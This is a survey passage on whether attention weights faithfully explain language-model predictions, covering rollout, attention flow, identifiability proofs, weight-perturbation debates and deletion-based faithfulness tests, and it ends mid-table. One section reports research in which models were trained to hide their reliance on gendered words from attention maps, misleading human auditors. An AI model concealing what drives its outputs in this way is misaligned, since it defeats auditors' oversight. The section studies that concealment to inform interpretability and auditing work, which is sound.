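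The original word can usually still be recovered from a position's vector after information from other words has been mixed in. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear transformation to map vectors from BERT's last layer back to the input, and it identified the right token within the sentence 93% of the time. It is therefore still reasonable to label a position in an upper layer with its word, but a head that attends there may also take in information from other words.

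*Telling BERT's full story* tests that assumption by comparing each head's attention weights with gradient measures of what the head takes in, across 1,800 short texts. The weights matched the contributions of the head's immediate inputs well, with a correlation above 0.85 in 90% of heads. But in the last four layers, their median correlation with the contributions of the original words was below 0.25. Most heads in these layers attended mainly to later positions, yet earlier and later words contributed about equally, because the vectors at those later positions already contained information from earlier words.

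Gradients are an approximation, valid for small changes, but they account for the feed-forward networks. These networks don't move content between positions, but they can amplify or suppress what attention has brought in. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) argues that averages of attention weights often miss indirect influence through these networks and residual connections. It also says ordinary gradients are too simple to capture such non-linear effects, and proposes adding second-order terms, which measure how the gradients change.

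### Rollout and attention flow

Two widely used methods try to trace attention through all layers back to the input words. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced both. They first average the weights of all heads in a layer, and then allow for the residual connection by assuming that it supplies half of each vector:

$$A=0.5\,W+0.5\,I$$

Here W is the table of averaged weights, and I is the identity matrix, which links each position only to itself. Attention rollout treats each weight as the fraction of content that passes along a link. It multiplies the adjusted tables of all layers together, which multiplies the fractions along each path and adds the results for all paths from an input token to the position of interest.

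Consider an invented encoder with two layers and three tokens: a classification marker, "staff" and "wonderful". In layer 2, the marker gives 0.10 of its attention to itself, 0.70 to "staff" and 0.20 to "wonderful". Halving these weights and adding 0.50 for the residual connection gives 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10. The table shows the adjusted weights and the results of both methods:

| | Marker | staff | wonderful |
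|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, from the marker | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Layer 1, from "staff" | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Layer 1, from "wonderful" | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Layer 2, from the marker | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Rollout, from the marker | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Attention flow, from the marker | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

For "wonderful", rollout adds 0.55 × 0.30 through the marker, 0.35 × 0.40 through "staff" and 0.10 × 0.90 through "wonderful" itself, for a total of 0.395. The last layer gives "staff" a much larger weight than "wonderful", but rollout ranks "wonderful" first because the vector at "staff" already included much of it.

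Attention flow treats each attention weight as the capacity of a pipe. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, and paths that share a pipe must share its capacity. The three paths to "wonderful" carry 0.30, 0.35 and 0.10, or 0.75 in total. The method calculates the flow for each token separately, so the results don't sum to 1.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow on a six-layer encoder that they had trained to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. In the last layer, the rank correlation with this change was 0.29 for plain attention weights, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. The correlation for plain weights in the first layer, where little mixing has happened yet, was almost as high, at 0.69.

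The correlations with gradients were much weaker for sentiment. In DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) trained to classify film reviews, they were 0.09 for the last layer's weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, compared with 0.46, 0.54 and 0.61 on the verb task. The sentiment test covered only 100 reviews, but it gives little reason to trust a rollout map of the restaurant review.

Both methods leave out the lengths and directions of the value vectors, the feed-forward networks and the differences between heads. Their results also depend on the assumption that attention supplies 50% of each vector and the residual connection supplies the rest. If attention supplied 20%, which is closer to the measured share, rollout in the invented example would give "wonderful" and "staff" nearly equal scores, 0.16 and 0.15. *FrugalPrompt* (2025) describes GlobEnc, a method that corrects some of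 these problems by applying rollout to vector lengths instead of attention weights. These lengths account for the residual connection and layer normalisation.

In decoders, rollout and flow are also biased towards early tokens, a problem Abnar and Zuidema anticipated. Information can only travel forwards through the text, so an early token has many more paths to the last position than a late one. Jin, Dong and Li (2026), in *RIFT*, calculate that in a 28-layer decoder the token just before the last has 28 paths to the last position, while a token 100 places back has about 3 × 10²⁷. If all links were equally strong, a token's flow score would grow in proportion to its distance from the end, and its rollout score would grow much faster.

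Real models come close to this. For 383 of 384 prompts given to Qwen3 models, flow ranked the tokens exactly from earliest to latest. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) also reports that rollout in Qwen2, Gemma2 and Llama 3.2 concentrates on a few unimportant tokens and is similar across sentences.

Jin and colleagues propose scoring each token by its single strongest path. They give every link a resistance of 1 divided by its adjusted weight, add the resistances along each path, and choose the path with the lowest total. To test the scores, they replaced tokens with others of the same kind and measured how much the model's preference for the answer changed. Across 576 prompts for Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models, the average rank correlation between the scores and this change was between 0.52 and 0.68, depending on the dataset. Rollout, flow and a token's distance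 from the end all did worse in every dataset.

This is good evidence that attention weights can be informative about influence when the method of combining them suits the task. But the tasks required the model to look up a letter or copy a word from a passage. In 94 to 100% of prompts, the best path from the answer word reached the last position in a single jump, as expected when a model copies. Jin and colleagues didn't test judgements about a whole review, which may depend on several words together.

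### Splitting a decoder's output among its input tokens

Other recent methods follow the vectors themselves. *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) splits the vector at every position into one part per input token. At the start, each position contains only its own token's part. The method then passes the parts through the model, keeping the attention weights and feed-forward neuron activity at their original values. At the end, the parts' contributions add up exactly to the logit of the predicted token. In one example, a sentence about an artist in Berlin ended with "the capital of", and Llama predicted "Germany". The method attributed 5.27 of the logit to "capital", 3.48 to "Berlin" and 1.14 to "artist".

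Hong and colleagues compared DePass with average attention, last-layer attention, rollout and three gradient methods on Llama-2-13b, using factual prompts and sentences in which the model must supply the right person's name. Masking the tokens that DePass scored highest reduced the probability of the correct answer more than masking the other methods' top tokens. When they kept only each method's top tokens and masked the rest, all the methods performed similarly, and the attention-based ones did slightly better.

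Even when the words' contributions add up exactly to the logit, the split between them may be wrong. A feed-forward neuron may respond only when "not" and "good" occur together, and no calculation can settle how much of its output belongs to each word. DePass divides the output with a softmax over how strongly each part activates the neuron, but any other shares that sum to 1 would also reproduce the logit. Keeping the attention weights fixed also leaves out the effect a word can have by changing where later positions attend, even if it passes on little content itself.

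*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) combines attention with gradients of the next token's logit. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) trains a simple model to predict, from the attention weights, what would happen if parts of the input were removed. It also describes a limit of any attention map of generated text. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it probably attends to words that support either, so a map for "cat" may also highlight the evidence for "dog".

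### Different weights can give the same output

Brunner and colleagues also proved that in long texts, different sets of attention weights can give a head the same output. Suppose each value vector is a single number, and "the", "staff" and "wonderful" have the values 0, 1 and 2. Weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 1.0, and so do weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. "Staff" has the largest weight in the first set and the smallest in the second, but later parts of the model receive the same output from the head in both cases.

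Different attention weights can give the same head output when a text has enough tokens. If the value vectors have d entries, keeping the output fixed places at most d conditions on the weights, and requiring them to sum to 1 adds another. A text of more than d + 1 tokens has more weights than conditions, so the weights can change without affecting the output or the sum. Softmax weights are always above zero, so they stay positive if the change is small enough. BERT's value vectors have 64 entries, so this applies to any text of more than 65 tokens. For a text of 128 tokens, the weights can change in at least 63 independent ways without affecting the head's output.

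The argument doesn't generally apply to short texts, such as the restaurant review, which has 11 tokens, or the film reviews that Kobayashi and colleagues used, which averaged 25. The argument also holds the value vectors fixed and allows any weights, whereas a real head has to compute its weights from queries and keys. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) points out that the size of the key vectors therefore also matters, and suggests making them smaller or the value vectors larger. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained models have usable alternative weights.

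Anyone with access to the model can also read the weights it actually used. If two people pay 3 and 5 euros towards an 8-euro bill, what each paid doesn't change because 4 and 4 would also have covered it. The proof does rule out the counterfactual claim that the output would have been different if the weights had been.

Brunner and colleagues proposed "effective attention", which removes every component of the weights that has no effect on the head's output. In BERT, this eliminated the peaks on separators in the middle layers and on punctuation in the last layers. However, effective attention can include negative values and doesn't have to sum to 1.

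In *On explaining with attention matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) reject the formal case against attention and offer "efficient attention" as a better solution. Their method removes only the components of the weights that affect neither the output nor the sum of the weights. Any two sets of weights with the same output then have the same efficient version, which Naim and Asher claim is always a probability distribution, with no negative values.

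The reply succeeds only in part. Efficient attention is unique for a given output, but Naim and Asher also prove that the original weights are not identifiable in texts of more than d + 1 tokens, as Brunner and colleagues had shown. A unique version also isn't necessarily informative. In the example with the values 0, 1 and 2, both sets of weights become one third for each token, so no word ranks above another. Naim and Asher also found that efficient attention tends to be fairly uniform.

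The claim about negative values is false. With the same three values and original weights of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98, efficient attention is about −0.15, 0.33 and 0.82. The proof works for two tokens but does not extend to longer texts.

Naim and Asher tested the method on four text classification datasets, and the predictions hardly changed when they replaced the original weights with the efficient ones. The method preserves the head's output by design, so this result confirms that the calculation works but doesn't show that the highest values fall on the words that matter. The models were also recurrent or simpler networks with a single attention layer, not transformers, so the tests didn't involve the mixing that makes a transformer's upper layers hard to interpret.

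## Experiments that change the attention weights

If a model's output depends on its attention weights, changing the weights should change the output. Researchers who tested this in 2019 often found that large changes to the weights hardly affected the prediction. Their models were mostly recurrent networks with one attention layer, which assigns one weight to each word. The results therefore apply only indirectly to transformers, which have many attention heads in many layers.

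### Shuffled and adversarial weights

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention weights faithfully explain predictions, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. Their main model was a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions and computes a vector, called a hidden state, for each word. An attention layer takes a weighted average of the hidden states, and a final layer turns that average into a prediction. The tasks included classifying film reviews, news and hospital records, answering questions, and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

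To test the first property, Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by attention, by gradients, and by how much the prediction changed when they deleted the word. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which takes the number of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total. A τ of 0.40 means that the rankings agree on 70% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. These are the averages, with a range where the two classes differed:

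| Dataset | Attention and gradients, LSTM | Attention and deletion, LSTM | Attention and gradients, no mixing of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews (SST) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| Whole film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Baseball or hockey posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN news | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

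The last column shows results for a simpler network that processes each word separately before the attention layer. Its weights agreed with gradients much better than the LSTM's. Jain and Wallace suspected that the LSTM's weights agreed less because each hidden state can contain information from the whole text, a problem that transformers share in their upper layers.

They acknowledged that the many irrelevant words in a text could add noise to τ, and that the rankings might still agree on the top few words. However, gradients and deletion generally agreed more with each other than with attention. Bibal and colleagues describe a later comparison of attention with five other explanation methods, which included tests on DistilBERT. No two of the methods agreed more than slightly, and the researchers who ran it concluded that agreement should not be a test of an explanation. On that view, a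 low τ doesn't show that attention is the method at fault.

For the second property, Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states fixed and changed only the weights. They shuffled the weights of each text 100 times and recorded the median change in the predicted probabilities. Many predictions hardly changed, even where one word had held a large weight. In one negative film review, the LSTM put a large weight on "waste" and gave a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. Shuffling changed this probability by a median of only 0.006.

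Jain and Wallace then searched for "adversarial" weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals but change the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). For the same review, the search moved the attention from "waste" to "was", and the probability remained 0.01. They measured the difference between two sets of weights with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets and reaches its maximum, about 0.69, when no word has weight in both. For many texts, the search found weights with a divergence close to the maximum. Records that the LSTM classified as showing diabetes were an exception, probably because a few words in them are decisive.

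The way these networks make a prediction helps to explain why the weights often matter so little. For a task with two classes, the final layer in effect gives each hidden state a score and averages the scores:

$$\hat{y}=\sigma\left(\sum_t \alpha_t s_t\right)$$

Here α is the attention weight at word t, s is the score of its hidden state, and σ is a function that turns the average into a probability. If all the hidden states have similar scores, any set of weights gives a similar prediction. Suppose that, in the restaurant review, "wonderful" has a weight of 0.8 and "cold" and "staff" have 0.1 each. Someone then swaps the weights of "wonderful" and "cold". With invented scores, the effect is:

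| Network | Score of "cold" | Score of "staff" | Score of "wonderful" | Probability of "positive" before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states mix words | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| No mixing | −3.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 0.89 | 0.11 |

In the first network, the hidden state at "cold" already contains the evidence from "wonderful". The stable prediction shows that the final layer can get this evidence from either position, but doesn't show that "wonderful" had no influence. Bibal and colleagues describe a study that fits this account, in which Mohankumar and co-workers made attention weights more faithful by training LSTMs to have more varied hidden states.

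### Removing the largest weights

A narrower test checks only whether the weights correctly rank the hidden states by their effect on the rest of the network, regardless of how those states were produced. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith set selected weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed. Without the rescaling, the weighted average of the hidden states would shrink towards zero in a way that never happened during training.

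They trained networks to sort Yahoo questions into ten topics and to predict the ratings of IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews. Some networks had attention over sentences, others over words. For the networks with attention over words, removing a single weight changed the predicted class in these shares of texts:

| Dataset | Recurrent, highest weight | Recurrent, random weight | No mixing, highest weight | No mixing, random weight |
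|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo | 9.3% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 1.8% |
| IMDB | 14.6% | 0.2% | 27.9% | 0.6% |
| Amazon | 7.9% | 1.1% | 27.3% | 4.1% |
| Yelp | 8.3% | 0.6% | 15.5% | 2.7% |

Removing the highest weight changed the decision far more often than removing a random one, so the weights carry some information about importance. But in the recurrent networks, removing the highest weight left the decision unchanged in 85 to 92% of texts. This could be partly because texts repeat information. A question about sport, for example, may contain several words that each reveal the topic, so losing any one of them does not change the decision.

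Serrano and Smith therefore removed weights one after another, starting with the largest, until the decision changed. They compared this order with a random one and with an order based on gradients, which measure how strongly a small change to each weight would affect the decision. The attention order often needed fewer removals than the random order but generally needed more than the gradient order. In 10 of the 16 networks that mixed words or sentences, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order for more than half of the texts. In all 16, it needed fewer at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more.

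Recurrent networks with attention over words often kept their decision until a large share of the words had been removed. Explaining such a decision by listing the words it depended on could require listing hundreds. Networks that mixed only neighbouring words changed their decisions much sooner, and networks that did no mixing changed theirs even sooner. In the networks without mixing, removing words in order of attention generally worked at least as well as removing them in order of gradient.

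Gradients were also less reliable than attention at finding one influential position. In 14 of the 24 networks, removing the item with the highest gradient changed fewer decisions than removing the item with the most attention. Attention was therefore a reasonable guide to a single important hidden state, but a poor one to the group that supported a decision.

### Training the whole network again

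Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the adversarial weights. Jain and Wallace had separated the weights from the part of the network that computes them and searched for new weights for each text independently. They had not shown that any trained network would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter ran four tests with the same kind of LSTM.

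Wiegreffe and Pinter first trained LSTMs whose attention weights were fixed to be equal for every word. On two news datasets, this hardly reduced performance. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.964 to 0.960 on one and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other. They dropped both datasets from the later tests, writing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". If a network performs almost as well without learned weights, studying those weights can't show much about why it produces its outputs.

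Next, they trained the LSTM eight times with different random starting values to see how much the weights vary when nobody tries to change them. The weights were similar from run to run on sentences from film reviews, but varied considerably on hospital records of patients without diabetes. Finding very different adversarial weights for those records is therefore less remarkable.

The third test gave the LSTM's weights to a simpler network that processes each word without its context. If the weights mark informative words, they should help this network too. For the fourth test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second LSTM to match the first one's predictions while making its attention weights as different as possible. They then gave these weights to the word-by-word network as well. The F1 scores were:

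| Network and weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Second LSTM, deliberately different weights | 0.690 | 0.938 | 0.815 | 0.905 |
| Word-by-word, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word-by-word, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
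| Word-by-word, weights from the first LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Word-by-word, weights from the second LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The second LSTM supports Jain and Wallace's main point. On IMDB, it performed as well as the first, although the average divergence between their weights was 0.615, close to the maximum of 0.69. On the diabetes records, a version with a divergence of 0.646 had an F1 score of 0.690, below the original 0.775, but a version with a divergence of 0.409 matched the original. Complete trained networks can thus make similar predictions with very different attention weights, but Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that this happens less easily than the text-by-text search had suggested.

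The word-by-word results support the other side by showing that ordinary training does direct attention towards informative words. The first LSTM's weights were more useful to the word-by-word network than the weights that network learned for itself, while the second LSTM's weights were worse than equal weights on SST and IMDB. However, this test measures how useful the words are to another network, not whether the LSTM depended on them. On IMDB, the second LSTM scored 0.905 with weights that gave the word-by-word network only 0.700, so an LSTM can classify well without putting its attention on words that are informative by themselves.

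### What each side required of an explanation

Jain and Wallace wanted the weights to explain a prediction uniquely, or nearly so. By that standard, their adversarial results are strong evidence against attention as an explanation. If attending to "was" would have produced the same answer, we can't say that the LSTM classified the film review as negative because it attended to "waste".

Wiegreffe and Pinter hold that attention may provide one explanation among several. If an explanation only has to give a plausible account of the decision, a second explanation doesn't make it false. Jain and Wallace themselves recognised that attention might identify enough evidence for a prediction without identifying all of it. In the review "The staff was wonderful and the food was delicious", either adjective might be enough for a positive label, so a map that highlighted only "wonderful" would be incomplete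 but not wrong. Finding that the weight could equally go to "delicious" would not count against that map. A map that highlights "was" is harder to defend, even if the hidden state there contains the evidence from both adjectives, because readers see only the word.

Serrano and Smith asked instead whether the highlighted items were necessary, meaning that removing them would change the decision. In the review with two favourable adjectives, "wonderful" would not be necessary, because "delicious" would remain. They found that the items with the largest weights are often not necessary, but their results do not establish whether those items would have been sufficient by themselves.

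The disagreement is therefore smaller than the titles of the two opposing papers suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that their adversarial networks should make researchers hesitate to treat attention as the only faithful account of a decision. They defended its use as a plausible account. Neither paper ran the test with human judges that this claim requires.

### Models that hide the words they use

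Attention can also mislead when someone deliberately trains a model to conceal what it relies on. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*. In one task, the label of each biography depended entirely on its gendered pronouns. An ordinary BERT classifier was 100% accurate and gave gendered words an average of 80.8% of the attention from its classification marker. When the model was trained to hide its reliance on these words, they received less than 0.001% of that attention, but accuracy was still 99.9%. A version that never saw the pronouns was only 72.8% accurate, so the model trained to hide its reliance must still have been using them.

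Recurrent networks could pass the information to neighbouring positions before the attention layer. A simpler network without such connections gave the hidden words much longer vectors, which made up for their small weights. This is a practical example of how a token's weight can differ from its contribution.

The altered maps misled three graduate students. They thought gender had influenced 66% of a recurrent network's predictions of people's occupations when they saw its original attention maps, but none when they saw maps from the altered network. These experiments show that an auditor can't use a model's attention maps to rule out bias, particularly if whoever trained the model had a reason to conceal it. They don't show that ordinary training hides important words in this way.

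### Recent tests on decoder models

More recently, Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, increased attention to function words and punctuation in decoders. They first measured how average attention falls with distance. A token 80 places back received 82% less attention than one 5 places back in OPT-1.3B, 90% less in Llama-3.2-1B and 92% less in the smallest GPT-2. They suspected that articles, prepositions and punctuation marks help to carry information over such distances. If these tokens help because the model attends to them, increasing that attention should help the model use earlier text.

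They added a bias to the attention scores before the softmax, in every head and layer:

$$A'_{ij}=\mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}+B_j\right)$$

Here q and k are the query and key vectors, and B is a constant δ if token j is an article, a common preposition or a punctuation mark, and 0 otherwise. With δ set to 2, average attention to these tokens five places back rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in Llama-3.2-1B. Dangal and Shakya give the overall increase as 16 to 24%. The effects were mostly small, with positive numbers for improvement:

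| Model | Random seeds | Overall effect | Largest reported changes, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | None | +0.33 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 | None | – |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | Mixed, close to zero overall | +2.82 at 15 tokens, −1.53 at 40 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2 | Harmful | −5.03 at 10 tokens |

Dangal and Shakya conclude that function words matter through the information in their vectors, not through how much attention they receive. That may be right, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. The models were small, and the two Llama models had only two random seeds each. The researchers checked the increase in attention only at a distance of five tokens, although they measured effects at distances of up to 90 tokens. They also report the effects as changes in "degradation", which they formally define only for attention, so it is unclear exactly how much the predictions changed.

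The increase in attention, 16 to 24%, was also much smaller than the bias would suggest, which made the test much milder. Adding 2 to a score multiplies the token's share by about 7.4 before the softmax rescales the weights. In a head where function words hold 20% of the attention, this would raise their share to 65% if all other scores stayed the same. In Llama-3.2-3B, the largest harm came with a δ of 0.1, the smallest bias tested, which makes a chance result more likely.

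Changing the text gave mixed results too. Dangal and Shakya found that, at 16 of 21 distances, replacing prepositions with line breaks lowered OPT's probability for a later word more than replacing the same number of content words did. This happened at 7 of 20 distances in GPT-2 and at none in Llama-3.2-1B, and average effects differed by up to a factor of two between repeated runs. Inserting commas at likely clause boundaries lowered GPT-2's probability for the target word by 0.007 at a distance of 80 tokens, compared with 0.029 for inserting random content words. Dangal and Shakya call this a benefit of commas, although the commas still lowered the probability and the content words went into different positions. In a separate count, 96 to 98% of the other positions in English text fell within the estimated reach of a function word or punctuation mark, but the estimates of reach were uncertain.

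The last experiment placed four invented facts in a text and tested whether the model ranked the correct name above three others, which would happen 25% of the time by chance. With the target fact 80 tokens back, OPT succeeded in 84.0% of trials, Llama-3.2-1B in 58.5% and GPT-2 in 10.0%. OPT's attention fell less with distance than Llama's, so one would expect OPT to do better if attention mattered, although Dangal and Shakya argue that the difference in attention would predict the opposite result. Their view is better supported by the fact that both models did better at 80 tokens than at 10, even though attention was lower. But the longer texts also had more space between the facts, which may have made the facts easier to tell apart.

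Without changing any weights, *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) compared attention in cases where an instruction not to use a particular word worked and cases where it failed. When the model would otherwise very probably have used the word, average attention to that word was 0.011 if the instruction failed and 0.012 if it worked. Average attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. An average attention map therefore couldn't show whether the model would follow the instruction, although averaging over heads may have hidden differences in a few of them.

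### What a changed model can and can't show

If changing the attention weights leaves the output the same, the output didn't depend on the exact weights, given the vectors they multiplied. This is evidence against a claim that the model needed to attend to a particular position. The word at that position may still have mattered, because other vectors may contain the same information.

A large change in the output is harder to interpret. Bibal and colleagues cite the objection that a model with edited weights is no longer a trained model, because its other parts weren't trained with such weights. In the restaurant review, the head gave the comma a weight of 0.80 and "wonderful" only 0.15. Swapping these weights would raise the contribution of "wonderful" from 0.30 to 1.60. Later layers might never have received such a large contribution from this head. If the prediction then changed, this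 unusual input could be the cause, so the change wouldn't show that the comma had been important.

The same caution applies to tasks in which attention seems to matter more. According to Bibal and colleagues, Vashishth and co-workers found that changing the weights considerably harms performance in translation, in tasks that compare two texts, and in networks with self-attention, the kind that transformers use. In classifiers that read a single text, by contrast, the attention layer acted more like a simple gate. The harm shows that the first group of networks needs suitable weights. Bibal and colleagues also take it as a sign that attention explains the model's behaviour in those settings, but attention sinks show that the largest weights in such a network need not mark the most important words.

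Transformers are harder to test this way because a change in one layer alters the vectors from which later layers compute their weights. Researchers can let the later weights change, but then the result reflects more than the original edit. They can instead hold the later weights fixed, but this creates another combination of weights and vectors that the model would not produce. Bibal and colleagues cite a philosophical argument by Grimsley and colleagues that attention weights alone can't be a causal explanation, because nobody can isolate their link with the output from the rest of the model.

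Retraining the whole network, as Wiegreffe and Pinter did, avoids such unnatural combinations but produces a different network. Its attention map is evidence against the original map only if models that make the same predictions also use the same reasoning process, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg identified. Two networks could reach the same label from different hidden states, and each map could then be accurate for its own network.

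## Experiments that remove words from the input

Researchers also test attention maps by deleting the words with the most attention, or all the other words, and running the model again. They do this because deleting a word removes it from the whole computation, whereas changing an attention weight leaves it available to other heads and layers. In transformers, the most-attended words usually matter more to the output than randomly chosen ones. How much more depends on the task, how many words the researchers delete and what they replace them with.

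### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The two standard measures come from ERASER, a benchmark that DeYoung and co-workers introduced in 2020. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the probability of the model's answer when someone deletes the highlighted words. Sufficiency is the fall when someone keeps only those words. With x for the whole text and r for the highlighted words:

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=p(x)-p(x\text{ without }r)$$

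$$\text{sufficiency gap}=p(x)-p(r\text{ alone})$$

Suppose a classifier gives a restaurant review a 0.90 probability of being positive, and "but", "the" and "was" receive the most attention. Removing these words lowers the probability to 0.85, so comprehensiveness is 0.05. Keeping only these words lowers it to 0.55, so the sufficiency gap is 0.35. A faithful attention map should have high comprehensiveness and a small sufficiency gap. This one has neither, because the model does almost as well without the highlighted words and little better than guessing with only those words.

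The two measures can also give conflicting results. In the review that praises both the "wonderful" staff and the "delicious" food, highlighting only "wonderful" gives a small sufficiency gap but low comprehensiveness. In "The food was not good", deleting "not" could reverse the label, but "not" alone gives almost no information about the food.

Another common test deletes words from the input in order of score, highest first, until the predicted label changes. A ranking is better if fewer deletions are needed. Serrano and Smith ran the same kind of test on recurrent networks, but they removed attention weights and left the words in the input.

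### Gradients and leave-one-out

The most direct alternative to attention is leave-one-out, which deletes each word in turn and records how much the output falls. For the 11-token review, this takes 12 runs of the model, one with the full text and one for each token. Some researchers set the word's vector to zero instead of deleting the word. Either way, leave-one-out underrates words that duplicate each other. If "wonderful" and "delicious" are each enough for a positive label, deleting either one changes little, so both get low scores.

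Gradient-based saliency estimates the effect of deleting a word without actually deleting it. It uses the word's gradient, which measures how much the output score would change with a small change to the word's vector. If each vector were a single number, "staff" might have a value of 0.1 and a gradient of 3, and "wonderful" a value of 2 and a gradient of 1. The output is more sensitive to "staff", but multiplying each gradient by its value gives estimated contributions of 0.3 for "staff" and 2 for "wonderful". Bastings and Filippova call the gradient-only score "sensitivity" and reserve "saliency" for the score that multiplies the gradient by the value.

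Gradients can also vanish when the model is already certain. Suppose the score rises in step with the value of "wonderful" until that value reaches 1, and then stays flat. At a value of 2 the gradient is 0, although removing the word would lower the score from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients deal with this by averaging the gradient at m points between a baseline b, such as zero, and the actual input:

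$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-b_i)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_{x_i} f\!\left(b+\tfrac{k}{m}(x-b)\right)$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half. Its average over many points is 0.5, and multiplying that by 2 gives 1, the correct effect.

Bastings and Filippova argue that saliency methods should replace attention when the goal is to find which input words were most relevant to a prediction. People who present attention as an explanation usually have this goal, and the explanation is usually meant for a developer, who needs faithfulness more than plausibility. Saliency methods are designed for this purpose and typically follow the computation from the input words to the output. Convenience is not a strong reason to prefer attention, since computing a gradient takes one line of code and one extra backward pass through the model. Bastings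 and Filippova also find it odd that researchers judge attention by its agreement with gradients when they could use the gradients themselves.

The argument is about what each method is designed to measure. Bastings and Filippova don't endorse any single saliency method, and they acknowledge evidence that some give unreliable results. Experiments are needed to show whether gradients find the influential words better than attention does in a given transformer.

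### Results for BERT-type encoders

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Enjoy the Salience*, compared the methods on five classification tasks, using BERT and two related encoders. Their attention score was the average attention from the classification marker in the last layer. They deleted tokens in order of importance and recorded the average share they had to remove before the label changed:

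| Order of deletion | Film reviews | News topics | Medical trials | Reading questions | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Attention | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Attention times its gradient | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Gradient times input | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

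Plain attention was best or joint best on four of the five tasks. Gradient times input was barely better than a random order on film reviews and slightly worse than random on tweets. Chrysostomou and Aletras note that Jain and co-workers also found in 2020 that attention generally did better than gradients. One likely reason is that a gradient describes the effect of a small change, and deleting a word is a large change.

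These results are evidence that last-layer attention is of some help in finding influential words, even though the vectors there contain information from the whole text. They give less support to attention as an explanation that a person could read. On film reviews, Chrysostomou and Aletras had to delete more than half of the tokens before the label changed, so a short list of highlighted words would not have explained the typical decision.

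### Decoder models and the number of words kept

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, a newer paper on decoders, found that a faithfulness score can depend on how many words a method keeps. It examines a "soft" test that keeps each word with a probability equal to its importance score and sets the vectors of the other words to zero. Methods that give high scores to many words therefore keep more of the text. For film reviews in Llama-3.1-8B, last-layer attention kept 17 words on average and random scores kept 80. The random scores achieved a sufficiency of 0.132, compared with 0.052 for attention (higher is better in this version), because they left more text for the model to use.

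The paper corrects this by raising all of a method's scores to a common power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of words. For example, scores of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04 keep 37% of the words on average. Their square roots, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, keep 53% without changing the order. After the correction, attention beat random scores on sufficiency for film reviews in both Llama and Mistral. Averaged over five datasets, it was close to the gradient methods on this measure. On comprehensiveness, it was about level with random scores in both models, so removing the attended words did little more harm than removing others. But in the larger Llama-3.1-70B, attention beat four standard gradient methods on both measures. Only the paper's own method, which combines attention with gradients, scored slightly higher on comprehensiveness.

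The same paper also reports a conventional test, which deletes words in steps of 5% and measures how often the label changes. In these results, higher is better:

| Model and task | Attention | Four gradient methods | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
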